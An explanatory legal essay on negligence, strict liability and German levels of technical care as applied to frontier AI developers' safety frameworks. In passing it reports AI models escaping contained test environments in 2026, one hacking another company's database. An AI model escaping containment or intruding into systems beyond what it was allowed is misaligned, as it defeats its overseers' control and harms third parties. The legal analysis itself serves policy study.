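# Legal standards of technical care and what they would require of frontier AI safety

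## How the law decides whether technical precautions were good enough

A standard of care is the level of caution that the law requires of people whose activities can hurt others, and someone who falls below it commits a breach. Judges and juries can usually set that level for a driver or a shopkeeper from common experience. They have less to rely on when a technology is new, because the engineers who understand it may still disagree about which precautions work and which are worth their cost. Courts must decide cases even when the engineers disagree. This old problem is now especially acute for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them).

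In the United States, whether technical precautions were good enough is mostly a question of tort law, the body of rules under which people sue for wrongful injuries. State judges built most of it case by case. Its most general part is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

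### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a frontier developer releases a model over the internet. Its engineers know of a filter that catches most requests for self-spreading malware, but the developer leaves it out because it slows the model down. A criminal uses the model to write a computer worm. The worm wrecks the freezer controls at a cold-storage company that has never dealt with the developer, and a warehouse of food spoils. This example is based on a hypothetical in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). To win a suit against the developer, the cold-storage company must ordinarily prove duty, breach, injury and causation, the four elements set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

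A duty of care is fairly easy to establish where the harm is physical. Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. Courts have made exceptions. They have held that a car dealer need not check whether customers have driving licences, and some have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse. An AI developer would probably ask for a similar exception, and van der Merwe and colleagues think courts in different states could rule differently.

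The technical argument is about breach. The company suing has to show that a reasonably careful developer would have fitted the filter, so both sides will call experts on what it costs, how often it fails and how many legitimate users it blocks. Evidence that competitors use such a filter would help the company considerably, because courts generally treat departing from an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following industry custom is a weaker defence for the developer, because courts have been free to find a whole industry careless since *The T.J. Hooper*, an American tugboat case of 1932.

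Causation has two parts. The first, factual cause, is whether the worm would have struck anyway. If the criminal could have had the same help from a rival's unfiltered model, the developer can argue that it would have. Under California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the test is whether the negligence was "a substantial factor" in the harm. The second part, proximate cause, is whether the link is direct enough to justify liability, which depends largely on foreseeability. Here the link between the developer and the freezers runs through a criminal. Courts now tend to find that a third party's misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Frontier developers will find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example,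 lists large-scale cyberattacks among the severe risks of the company's own models.

The remaining element is damage. Spoiled food and broken controls qualify, but lost revenue alone often would not, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss. This limit matters a good deal for AI. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and ran a hacking operation against another company's online database. Ramakrishnan imagines a related case in which a model repeatedly enters a database and destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and fend it off. He reads present law as giving the owner no claim in tort, however careless the developer was. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to such cases and base its content on the criminal law on computer intrusion.

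### Liability with and without fault

Under strict liability, the argument about the filter would not matter. The cold-storage company would still have to prove that the model caused its loss, but the developer would then have to pay even if it had taken every sensible precaution. American courts apply this rule to activities they class as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and someone blasting dynamite nearby, and argues that frontier AI development should be classed the same way.

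Whether the law treats an activity as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, depends on how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. There is a serious argument that training frontier models qualifies, since only a few firms do it and the potential harm is very large. But courts seldom recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically decline to impose strict liability for a dangerous object once the maker has sold it or otherwise given up control of it. Another possible basis for liability is product liability law, which mixes strict and fault-based rules, but no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

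Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that the developer does not capture. If a model taught programming so well that a novice learned enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though it captured little of the value of the teaching to everyone else. The developer would then have reason to make its model refuse far too much, including questions about safe doses of a common medicine. One reply comes from an English court, which said in an 1880 case about a dangerous machine that an activity ought to stop if its profits cannot cover the damage it does. Ramakrishnan answers that useful products such as vaccines have probably left the market for this reason. His examples are persuasive against a blanket rule, but less so against a narrow one for models that escape from a developer's own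 premises, where no user's access is at stake.

An outsider must also prove fault, which is hard because the company holds the evidence and many of the independent experts used to work for a frontier developer or depend on one for access. Ramakrishnan proposes a compromise. If a model's behaviour is plainly defective, for example if it urges a user to commit suicide, that behaviour alone should be enough to put the question of breach to a jury. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

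### Rules before the harm and damages after it

Tort law applies after someone has been hurt. A legislature can act earlier, by requiring a licence before a company trains or releases a model, or by imposing safety duties and fining companies that ignore them. The two approaches can operate separately. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that don't. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the Act creates no new liability for the harm itself. The cold-storage company would therefore still have to rely on negligence.

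Regulation and lawsuits each cover some of the other's weaknesses. A regulator has to update its requirements before the danger arrives, usually with less expertise than the companies it supervises, and those companies may win undue influence over it. Courts can look at one set of facts with hindsight, and companies find it harder to lobby courts in fifty states than a single agency. But a lawsuit can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle without producing new law. A victim may never learn that AI played a part. Damages beyond what a company owns also add no deterrence, which is a real limitation when the feared harm is thousands of deaths.

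Ramakrishnan adds that liability can have two perverse effects. A developer that expects to be sued has less reason to investigate and disclose what its models have done, although society depends heavily on developers for that knowledge. And a developer already facing ruinous damages may rush into riskier work in the hope of earning enough to survive. So even a leading defender of negligence liability concludes that frontier AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs, with independent parties empowered to check developers' work. Van der Merwe and colleagues would also choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, with tort law serving as a stopgap and later as a supplement.

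### Why legislatures write "reasonable care"

A legislature could avoid many disputes by writing exact specifications, as it does with speed limits, but specifications for frontier AI would soon be out of date. On one widely used coding benchmark, models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted by Ramakrishnan. A legal danger threshold based on such a test would soon have stopped distinguishing between models. Some dangers have no settled test that a statute could specify. OpenAI, for example, calls its own approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". A closed list of precautions also gives companies little reason to go beyond it.

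Lawmakers use broad phrases to describe the care they require. In the findings of the California act, legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. European laws often refer to the "state of the art". Such wording lets the duty grow with the technology without repeated amendments, and allows for differences between developers' situations. However, a developer cannot be sure beforehand what will satisfy a court. "State of the art" is especially unclear because different laws use it for different levels of care. German law has three separate terms for these levels, ranging from what most practitioners accept to what is considered necessary according to the latest science.

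### What frontier developers do at present

An open-ended legal phrase takes much of its meaning from actual practice. Many frontier developers describe their practice in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, when the testing organisation METR compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards on released models, and eleven include security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven state an intention to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities.

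Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do, or help someone do. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements. The company tracks four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. For all but manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing capability. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. In February 2025 OpenAI thought its models were close to reaching that tier for biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one had. The company concedes that a model can pass some of these tests and still have crossed the threshold, because better tools or prompting may later bring out more of its capabilities.

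Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that an automated assessment had found little behaviour such as deceiving people or going along with a user's misuse. Later that year, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty following incidents in cybersecurity tests.

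Safeguards against misuse include training a model to refuse, scanning requests for suspicious patterns and checking users' identities. A developer can also restrict who gets the model, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. These measures work only while the developer controls the weights. Anyone with modest skill who obtains the weights can train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI says it protects its weights with measures including encryption, detailed logging and a rule that several people must approve access.

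Monitoring and incident reporting are meant to catch what the tests missed. OpenAI describes automated detection, escalation by employees and reports from users, all feeding a response plan under which it notifies the authorities where the law requires it. Monitoring also matters inside the company, because developers use their strongest models for their own research. *The Conscience Fallacy* reports METR's argument that testing shortly before public release is inadequate because the risk begins earlier, during development and internal use.

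### The level of care and who fixes its content

What any legal rule would demand of these practices depends on how much care a frontier developer must take and who determines what that care consists of at a given moment. A single phrase can seem to answer both questions. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to keeping the document "state-of-the-art", which sounds demanding, but the framework does not define the term. OpenAI's own legal department, working with colleagues, determines which updates the commitment requires.

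The same phrase could require different tests depending on whether a regulator, an outside auditor or a jury that has heard experts applies it. In the European Union, standards bodies can also influence the decision through harmonised standards that shift the burden of proof. The level of care required matters too, even if the legal department remains the one deciding. The department would have much less to update if the framework had only to match what most developers do than if it had to match the best practice found anywhere in the industry.

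*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. A legal duty to match the best existing framework would therefore still leave undone much of what the graders looked for.

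## The three German levels of technical requirement

German statutes use three phrases to specify how advanced a technical precaution must be. From the lowest level of care to the highest, they are the accepted rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*), the state of technology (*Stand der Technik*) and the state of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*). The standard account of how they differ comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978; BVerfGE 49, 89), a dispute over a nuclear reactor.

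### The Kalkar case

On 18 December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a nuclear power station at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. It was to be a fast breeder, a type of reactor designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it consumes. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed the authorities to license such a plant only if the applicant had taken the precautions against damage that were necessary under the state of science and technology, but the act did not list those precautions.

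The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked and lost in the local administrative court. The appeal judges thought that parliament had to set more concrete criteria for a technology with such consequences for public safety and citizens' rights. According to a summary of their reasoning, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), they considered the section incompatible with the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law so far as it allowed fast breeder reactors. They referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

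On 8 August 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld section 7. It agreed that parliament itself must make decisions that deeply affect people's freedom and living conditions, and that allowing nuclear power was one of them. But parliament had already made that decision by passing the act, which covered fast breeders too. Kalkar was only a prototype, and nobody could yet know whether a whole industry of such reactors would bring the dangers the appeal judges feared. If those dangers became probable, parliament would have a duty to act again. Until then the assessment was political, and judges had no legal criteria for replacing it with their own.

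The remaining objection was that the wording was too vague. The judges admitted that an open phrase shifts work from parliament to officials, and to the courts if someone sues. They gave the usual defence that an open phrase keeps up with technology without amendments, and tied it to the constitution by calling such wording "a dynamic protection of fundamental rights". They thought that rigid rules would set safety back, and that some legal uncertainty was tolerable where parliament could otherwise pass only impractical rules or none.

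Heselhaus (2023), in *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, adds that open clauses have a practical advantage, because they prevent an operator with a long-running licence from relying on the standard that applied when the licence was granted. These advantages depend on officials keeping up with technical change. Heselhaus counts poor enforcement among the dangers of open clauses, and the neighbours of a plant gain nothing from a dynamic phrase if the authority never asks what has changed.

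### What each level requires

The Constitutional Court described the levels in a few sentences, and later writers have filled in the detail.

| | Accepted rules of technology | State of technology | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must show | It followed established methods | It used advanced measures that are known to work | It took every precaution that current science holds necessary |
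| Whose opinion counts | The majority of practitioners | Leading experts; the authority or court weighs their disagreements | Researchers in all relevant fields, including outsiders |
| Proof in practice | Needed | Successful trials can be enough | Not needed |
| Wide use | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Lag behind research | Long | Short | Little or none |
| Cost | Counts | Counts, usually through a test of proportionality | Disputed |
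| Typical use | Building law | Pollution control, IT security of critical infrastructure | Nuclear licensing |

The accepted rules of technology come from building law. Section 319 of the Criminal Code, for example, punishes builders who break them and so endanger someone's life. Sandra Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, explains that a method counts as an accepted rule if it has proven itself in practice and most experts accept it, even if better technology exists. Courts presume that the published norms of DIN, the German standards institute, are accepted rules, though a party can rebut the presumption. The level is easy to apply because a judge only has to find out what most practitioners think. But, as the Constitutional Court noted, it lags behind developing technology. A better method becomes compulsory only after most of the trade has adopted it,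 so the duty rises slowly in trades that are slow to change.

English translations of German statutes usually call the middle level the "state of the art". The Federal Immission Control Act, Germany's main statute on air pollution and noise, defines it by reference to advanced processes whose development indicates that they are suitable in practice for limiting emissions. The Act gives special weight to comparable processes that have already worked in operation. In his 1981 lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, the jurist Peter Marburger reads this to mean that a measure need not be widely used yet, provided that trials make its suitability appear certain. Schmitz would usually place the threshold a little later, when a product is mature enough to go on sale. A precaution that a company develops for its own use and never sells could therefore meet Marburger's test, but might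 never meet one that depends on a market.

A court applying the middle level can no longer rely on the majority view among experts, and has to assess their disputes itself. It also has to consider cost, which Schmitz and Heselhaus treat slightly differently. Schmitz treats the level as objective, so the state of technology is the same for rich and poor operators. Cost is considered afterwards, because statutes generally require only measures that are "appropriate" or proportionate to the risk. Heselhaus compared the EU, Germany, Austria and Switzerland and found that all four consider economic interests at the two lower levels, sometimes only implicitly. He includes economic acceptability in his description of the middle level. The EU's definition of "best available techniques" for industrial emissions, which German lawyers treat as the minimum content of the state of technology in that field,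 also includes it. The two approaches may often lead to the same outcome, but Schmitz's seems more revealing because the operator has to admit that a better measure exists and then justify not using it.

*Implementing the “state of the art”*, from the German government's IT security office (BSI), explains how to determine the state of the art, for example from existing standards or from models that have succeeded in practice. The IT Security Act of 2015 applied this level to operators of critical infrastructure such as water, energy and hospitals. Germany has since rewritten the relevant provisions to implement NIS2, the EU's second directive on network security.

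The highest level moves the duty to what Marburger, borrowing a phrase, calls the front of scientific progress. The authority must consider research from every relevant discipline, and an outsider's findings count in principle as much as the prevailing view. Marburger adds that only hypotheses that have survived experimental testing count, because a rule that followed every new theory would introduce more error than the lower levels do and could make plants less safe. This restriction is sensible for a new type of valve but harder to apply to a rare catastrophe, which is the main reason for having the highest level and which nobody can test by experiment.

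### When nobody can yet build the necessary precaution

Suppose scientists establish that a breeder reactor needs a certain kind of containment that no engineer can build yet. An operator subject to the state of technology would not have to install it, since that level includes only workable measures. But at the highest level, on the usual reading of the *Kalkar* decision, the authority must refuse the licence.

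This follows because section 7 makes the necessary precaution a condition of the licence, with no exception for precautions that do not exist yet. Schmitz likewise says the highest level requires attention to the latest scientific knowledge, whether or not a measure is technically feasible and available. Marburger derives a similar rule from the German state's constitutional duty to protect life. He concludes that the state may not permit a new technology while its risks are not sufficiently controllable.

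The rule is severe, but it applies only to precautions that scientists consider necessary, so an operator can still win by showing that a missing device would merely be an improvement. It also requires a permission that someone can withhold. A court that hears a damages claim after an accident cannot refuse a licence, and could at most hold that the operator should not have gone ahead.

### Residual risk

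The Constitutional Court accepted that the authority may license a nuclear plant even though nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. The plant's neighbours have to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the operator has taken every required precaution. In a passage that Marburger quotes, the court reasoned that scientific knowledge is always an approximation, which any new experience may correct. A state that insisted on certainty would therefore have to ban technology. The court instead applied a standard it called practical reason, under which the authority may grant the licence if, by the state of science and technology, an accident appears practically impossible.

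How improbable an accident must be depends on how bad it would be. The court required the probability to be as low as possible, and lower still as the type and consequences of the harm become more serious. Marburger defines technical risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its extent, which makes it possible to put the idea in numbers. If the law tolerated a fixed expected harm R, an accident causing harm D could have a probability of at most

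p = R / D

so that ten times the harm would allow a tenth of the probability. An accident that kills ten people once in 10,000 years and one that kills 10,000 people once in ten million years both average one death per thousand years. The court did not adopt this formula. Its wording would also fit a steeper rule, under which the larger accident would have to be rarer than that.

The court also did not choose a value for R, and Marburger doubts that one could be calculated. He considers it a value judgement whether danger begins at a yearly probability of one in 100,000, one in a million or one in ten million per plant. The Atomic Energy Act leaves that judgement to the executive, and courts have refused to replace it with their own, according to a ruling quoted in IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a brief against another nuclear plant.

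Marburger's main objection to the court's decision is that, taken literally, it makes the limits of human knowledge the only limit on precautions, so cost never counts. Engineers can nearly always add another safeguard if cost is ignored, so the duty would have no end. He thinks the judges cannot have meant this, since the constitution also requires state measures to be proportionate. He would ignore cost wherever the danger is clear. In the grey zone between danger and acceptable risk, he would let the operator stop once an accident is sufficiently improbable and further safeguards would cost out of all proportion to what they add. In cases of doubt, he would put safety first. His point about endless safeguards is hard to answer, but his solution depends heavily on who decides where clear danger ends and the grey zone begins. An operator will usually want that line drawn so that cost counts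 in more cases.

### Scoring a security measure

Officials and companies need a way to tell which level a measure has reached. The best-known method comes from IT security, where the German industry association TeleTrusT (2023) publishes a guideline on what the "state of the art" requires under the 2015 act and EU data protection law. It aims to update the guideline every two years.

UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a presentation by an Austrian consultancy that took part in the work, describes the method. A task force of more than forty people first decides whether to include a proposed measure. If it does, someone writes a description, and the task force assesses the measure, approves it for publication and later reassesses it. The assessment rates, from low to high, how far leading experts recognise the measure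 and how well it has proved itself in practice. A measure that scores low on both belongs to the highest legal level. It passes into the state of technology around the time it enters the market, and belongs to the accepted rules when both scores are high. Schmitz quotes a last stage from the guideline, in which a measure loses recognition and companies can no longer use it.

High scores therefore lead to the lowest legal level, because the scales measure how mature a measure is. This works well for the two lower levels, where the legal test is maturity, but less well for the highest. In the *Kalkar* decision, the highest level is a duty to take all the precautions that are necessary according to science, some of which may be decades old, whereas on TeleTrusT's chart it is where new ideas start.

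The levels differ in what they require of a waterworks whose engineers log in from home to adjust the pumps. Suppose most waterworks have for years protected such logins with an encrypted connection and a strong password, without trouble. This protection is enough at the level of the accepted rules, and an expert witness need only confirm that the profession generally uses it.

The state of technology requires more. UNINET places two further measures at this level: multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and endpoint detection and response, software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder. The waterworks cannot defend itself by saying that other waterworks lack them. It can argue that they cost too much, but the 2015 act requires comparing the cost with the consequences of a failure. The cost of phones and software licences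 will seldom look disproportionate to the loss of a town's water supply.

German law does not apply the highest level to waterworks, but a hypothetical case shows how it would differ from the middle level. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. UNINET, in an example it labels as constructed, classed it as not yet state of technology in April 2025. Suppose researchers have established that the login needs such encryption, but the pumps' old controllers cannot run it. At the middle level, the waterworks could keep the link open while it waited for better controllers. At the highest level, if the link needed a licence, the authority would have to refuse one, and the engineers would have to drive to the pumps.

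The guideline has no legal force, but auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025). Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reported that a revised edition appeared in 2025 in German, English and Dutch. Because the guideline is influential, it matters who does the scoring. The experts named in the 2023 edition include two from CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint detection software. TeleTrusT itself complains about a lack of openness in the water industry's security standard, which in 2017 became the first industry standard to obtain official approval. The association says it remains unclear what criteria the industry used to choose the measures and the government's security office used to approve them.

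### Using the levels in EU law

Schmitz wants to apply the German scheme to EU law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, its first directive on network security (which NIS2 has replaced) and its telecommunications code all refer to the "state of the art" in security without defining it. She argues that the Constitutional Court described its levels without tying them to nuclear power, so they can apply to any technology and at EU level. "State of the art" in these laws would then mean the middle level. A company could not excuse itself by pointing to what most others do, but it would not have to adopt ideas that exist only in a laboratory.

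Heselhaus's comparison gives her some support, because he could assign the wide variety of technology clauses he found in EU and Swiss law to the same three basic types. But the German court's decision does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which gives terms in EU law their own meaning. Many of the EU provisions also require companies only to take the state of the art into account, along with cost and risk, which is weaker than a duty to reach it.

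Schmitz also points out that "state of the art" is used differently in tort law, as a defence to product liability. A manufacturer can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This use is closer to the highest German level. Anyone who relies on the scheme therefore has to check which level each statute's wording fits.

### Blurred boundaries

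The most common criticism is that the boundaries between the levels are unclear. Schmitz concedes that the border between the state of technology and the accepted rules can be fluid, because a measure moves from one to the other as it spreads. UNINET's chart marks the transitions as gradual. In 1981 Marburger reported a deeper complaint from German critics, who thought the phrases so empty that authorities and courts were in reality deciding how much risk the public must bear, a task beyond their abilities, while companies could not plan large investments. A structural engineer checking a concrete ceiling needs to know the thickness, the concrete mix and the arrangement of the steel, none of which the phrase "accepted rules" specifies. Some critics wanted binding regulations with such details, and one proposed expert bodies whose decisions would have the force of law.

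Marburger took the complaint seriously, agreeing that each open clause is unfinished legislation and that parliament may be avoiding political responsibility when it writes too many. The Constitutional Court answered that the law must accept uncertainty if protection is to stay up to date. Technical standards can reduce that uncertainty. Heselhaus observes that in all four legal systems they often set a minimum while they are in force, so officials only have to find out what has changed since. The EU goes further for industrial emissions, with a regular procedure in which officials and interested parties determine the best available techniques and the EU makes the conclusions binding.

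Standards of this kind give the ceiling engineer the numbers, but they cannot establish exactly when multi-factor authentication stopped being advanced and became ordinary. Many disputes will not depend on the exact date, because the levels differ most clearly in the excuses they allow. An operator bound by the state of technology cannot excuse leaving out a precaution by arguing that hardly anyone else takes it, even if experts disagree about how advanced it is. If the standard is the state of science and technology, the operator cannot argue that a necessary precaution is impossible to build.

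## When a whole industry can be negligent

American judges developed a rule much like Germany's "state of technology" standard through ordinary accident suits, without a statute. The best known of these suits concerned two tugs without working radios.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the last harbour of refuge before New York. They met a gale the next day near Atlantic City. The rear barge of each tow sprang a leak, its pumps failed, and it sank, but the crews survived.

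Four other tugs with similar tows had turned into the breakwater on the 8th. The masters of three of them testified that they had done so largely because of radio weather reports, which a government station at Arlington broadcast twice a day. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard none of them. Each had his own radio on board, but the *Hooper*'s seldom worked and the *Montrose*'s was a defective homemade set. The *Montrose*'s master admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts. The owners of the coal and the barges therefore blamed the company that owned the tugs, although no statute required it to provide receivers.

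In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, held the tug company at fault because radios had become regular equipment. One of the company's own witnesses, the master of another tug, had said that 90% of coastwise tugs carried them, and Coxe thought their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". On this view the company had fallen behind the rest of its industry, so Coxe could find it at fault without criticising the industry's usual practice.

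On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) agreed with the result but denied that there was a custom. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, he wrote, and the others relied on their crews, so far as they relied on anyone. Coxe seems to have counted tugs that had a radio on board, while Hand counted owners who provided one. The evidence was also inconsistent. Coxe reports a master's testimony that his company had equipped all its seagoing tugs with radios, but lists that master's tug among those whose radio belonged to the master.

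Hand therefore had to explain why a company should have provided something that most of its competitors did not. A suitable receiver cost little, worked fairly reliably and gave warnings that a tug could get in no other way. Tugs pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile especially needed these warnings because they could hardly manoeuvre. Hand accepted that what is prudent is usually what people commonly do, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He held that a trade may never set its own test and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

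Lawyers remember the case for these sentences, though Hand did not need them to decide it. He had just found that some tugs had proper sets and others did not, and he wrote that in such a case a court can at least say that those who thought the device necessary were right and the others "too slack". This narrower ground may be more useful against a frontier developer than the famous one. For example, four of the twelve safety frameworks that METR compared gave no conditions for halting development. Someone suing one of those four developers would not have to persuade a court that the whole industry was careless, but would still have to prove that such a condition was reasonable and that it would have prevented the harm.

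### What usual practice proves

The rule was already old in 1932, when Hand cited Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1903 opinion in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*. That opinion is in one respect the stronger authority, because the railway actually relied on custom. Behymer, a brakeman with three months' service, had climbed onto freight cars in Texas to release the brakes. Everyone involved knew that ice covered the roofs. The engine moved the cars and stopped suddenly, throwing him off balance. His trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars.

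The railway asked the trial judge to tell the jury that its liability depended on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. The judge refused, and the Supreme Court agreed with him. Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. He conceded that freight trains always jerk somewhat, but a jury could still find a duty to stop gently when the crew knew that a man was standing on an icy roof. Similarly, if a developer finds in its own tests that a new model is far better than its predecessors at breaking into computer systems, release practices that were reasonable for the older models would be weak evidence of what is reasonable for the new one.

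Custom more often helps the injured person. Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in New York, was getting out of his bath in 1976 when the door, made of ordinary glass, shattered and cut him severely. His experts testified that shatterproof material had come into common use for bathrooms since the early 1950s. The landlords' own managing agent agreed that since at least 1965, landlords installing bathroom glass had used plastic or safety glass. A jury awarded Trimarco $240,000, after deducting 40% for his own carelessness.

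On appeal to New York's highest court, Judge Fuchsberg (1982) explained in *Trimarco v. Klein* why custom is such good evidence. It reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution works in practice, and gives everyone else in the trade a chance to learn of it. A custom need not be universal to count, so long as it is fairly well defined and someone in the same business ought to know of it. But the jury must also find the custom reasonable, since customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else". The court held that Trimarco had proved enough for a jury to find negligence, but it ordered a new trial on liability because the jurors had heard about a safety-glass statute that did not apply to doors installed before July 1973.

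The door had been in place for years, and nobody claimed that installing it had been careless. Fuchsberg left it to the jury to decide whether the modest cost of safety glass and its growing use had since made the door unacceptable. A developer that still serves a model released two years ago could face the same argument about safeguards that have since become common on new models.

In *Munzer v Town of Hempstead* (2004), a New York appeals court ordered a new trial partly because the trial judge had restricted testimony from a consultant on recreational safety. The court repeated that departure from a general custom may be evidence of negligence. Courts elsewhere still cite Hand for the rule that following custom is not conclusive proof of reasonable care, as a federal court in Wisconsin did in 2023 in a suit against the machinery maker Caterpillar. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) found in *An Initial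 Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that courts likewise almost never treat compliance with written standards as conclusive.

### Weighing cost against risk

If custom does not settle what a careful company would do, a court needs another test. Judge Learned Hand offered one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), another case about barges. In January 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted the lines holding a row of six barges at a Manhattan pier, and the row soon broke adrift. One barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because her attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The court found that he had invented his excuse for being away.

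The judges had to decide whether the owner should bear part of the loss because the barge's attendant was away. Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases and said there could be none, because an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand thought it fair to require someone on board during working hours in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, so the owner lost a third of its claim for the sinking. Hand left open whether an attendant also had to stay at night, and added that if the custom was otherwise, this might be a situation "where custom should control" rather than the court's own calculation.

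Precautions seldom remove a risk completely. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, therefore reads P as the difference that the precaution makes to the probability. Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, likewise compares a precaution's cost with its expected benefit. If P₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it, leaving it out is negligent when

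B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Consider again the developer that left out a filter against requests for self-spreading malware. Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter would cost $20 million a year in computing and lost business, and that a worm would do $5 billion of damage. The chance of such a worm is 1% a year without the filter and 0.4% with it. The filter's expected benefit is then

(0.01 − 0.004) × $5 billion = $30 million a year

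This exceeds the cost, so the developer was negligent. Using the full 1% instead of the difference would give $50 million. A court that made this mistake would also find a developer negligent for omitting a $40 million filter, even though the filter would cost more than the harm it prevented.

The calculation looks precise because the example supplies the probabilities. Suppose the experts disagree only about how likely a worm is without the filter. They still accept that the filter would prevent six worms out of ten.

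| Yearly chance without the filter | Yearly chance with it | Expected benefit | Negligent to omit a $20 million filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $150 million | Yes |
| 1% | 0.4% | $30 million | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | $15 million | No |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | $3 million | No |

The verdict changes at an annual probability of about 0.67%, or one in 150. Two experts who put the probability at 1% and 0.5% are close by the standards of forecasting rare events, but their estimates lead to opposite verdicts.

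Experience would not settle the matter quickly. Suppose twelve developers run comparable models for five years, a total of sixty company-years, and no such worm appears. If the true chance of one were 1% a year for each company, and the years were independent, the probability of this clean record would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If the true chance were 0.1%, the probability would be about 94%. The clean record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.7, and a jury that had good reasons for believing the higher figure could keep believing it. Near misses, such as the 2026 incidents in which models broke out of test environments, help somewhat, but someone still has to estimate how often a near miss becomes a disaster.

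A jury that cannot decide should find for the developer, because the company suing has to prove negligence. This gives a developer some reason not to measure the probability of harm. It also means that the Hand test, despite its apparent rigour, may require the least care when risks are poorly understood. Under the German Constitutional Court's approach in the *Kalkar* case, by contrast, an applicant for a reactor licence had to show that an accident was practically impossible.

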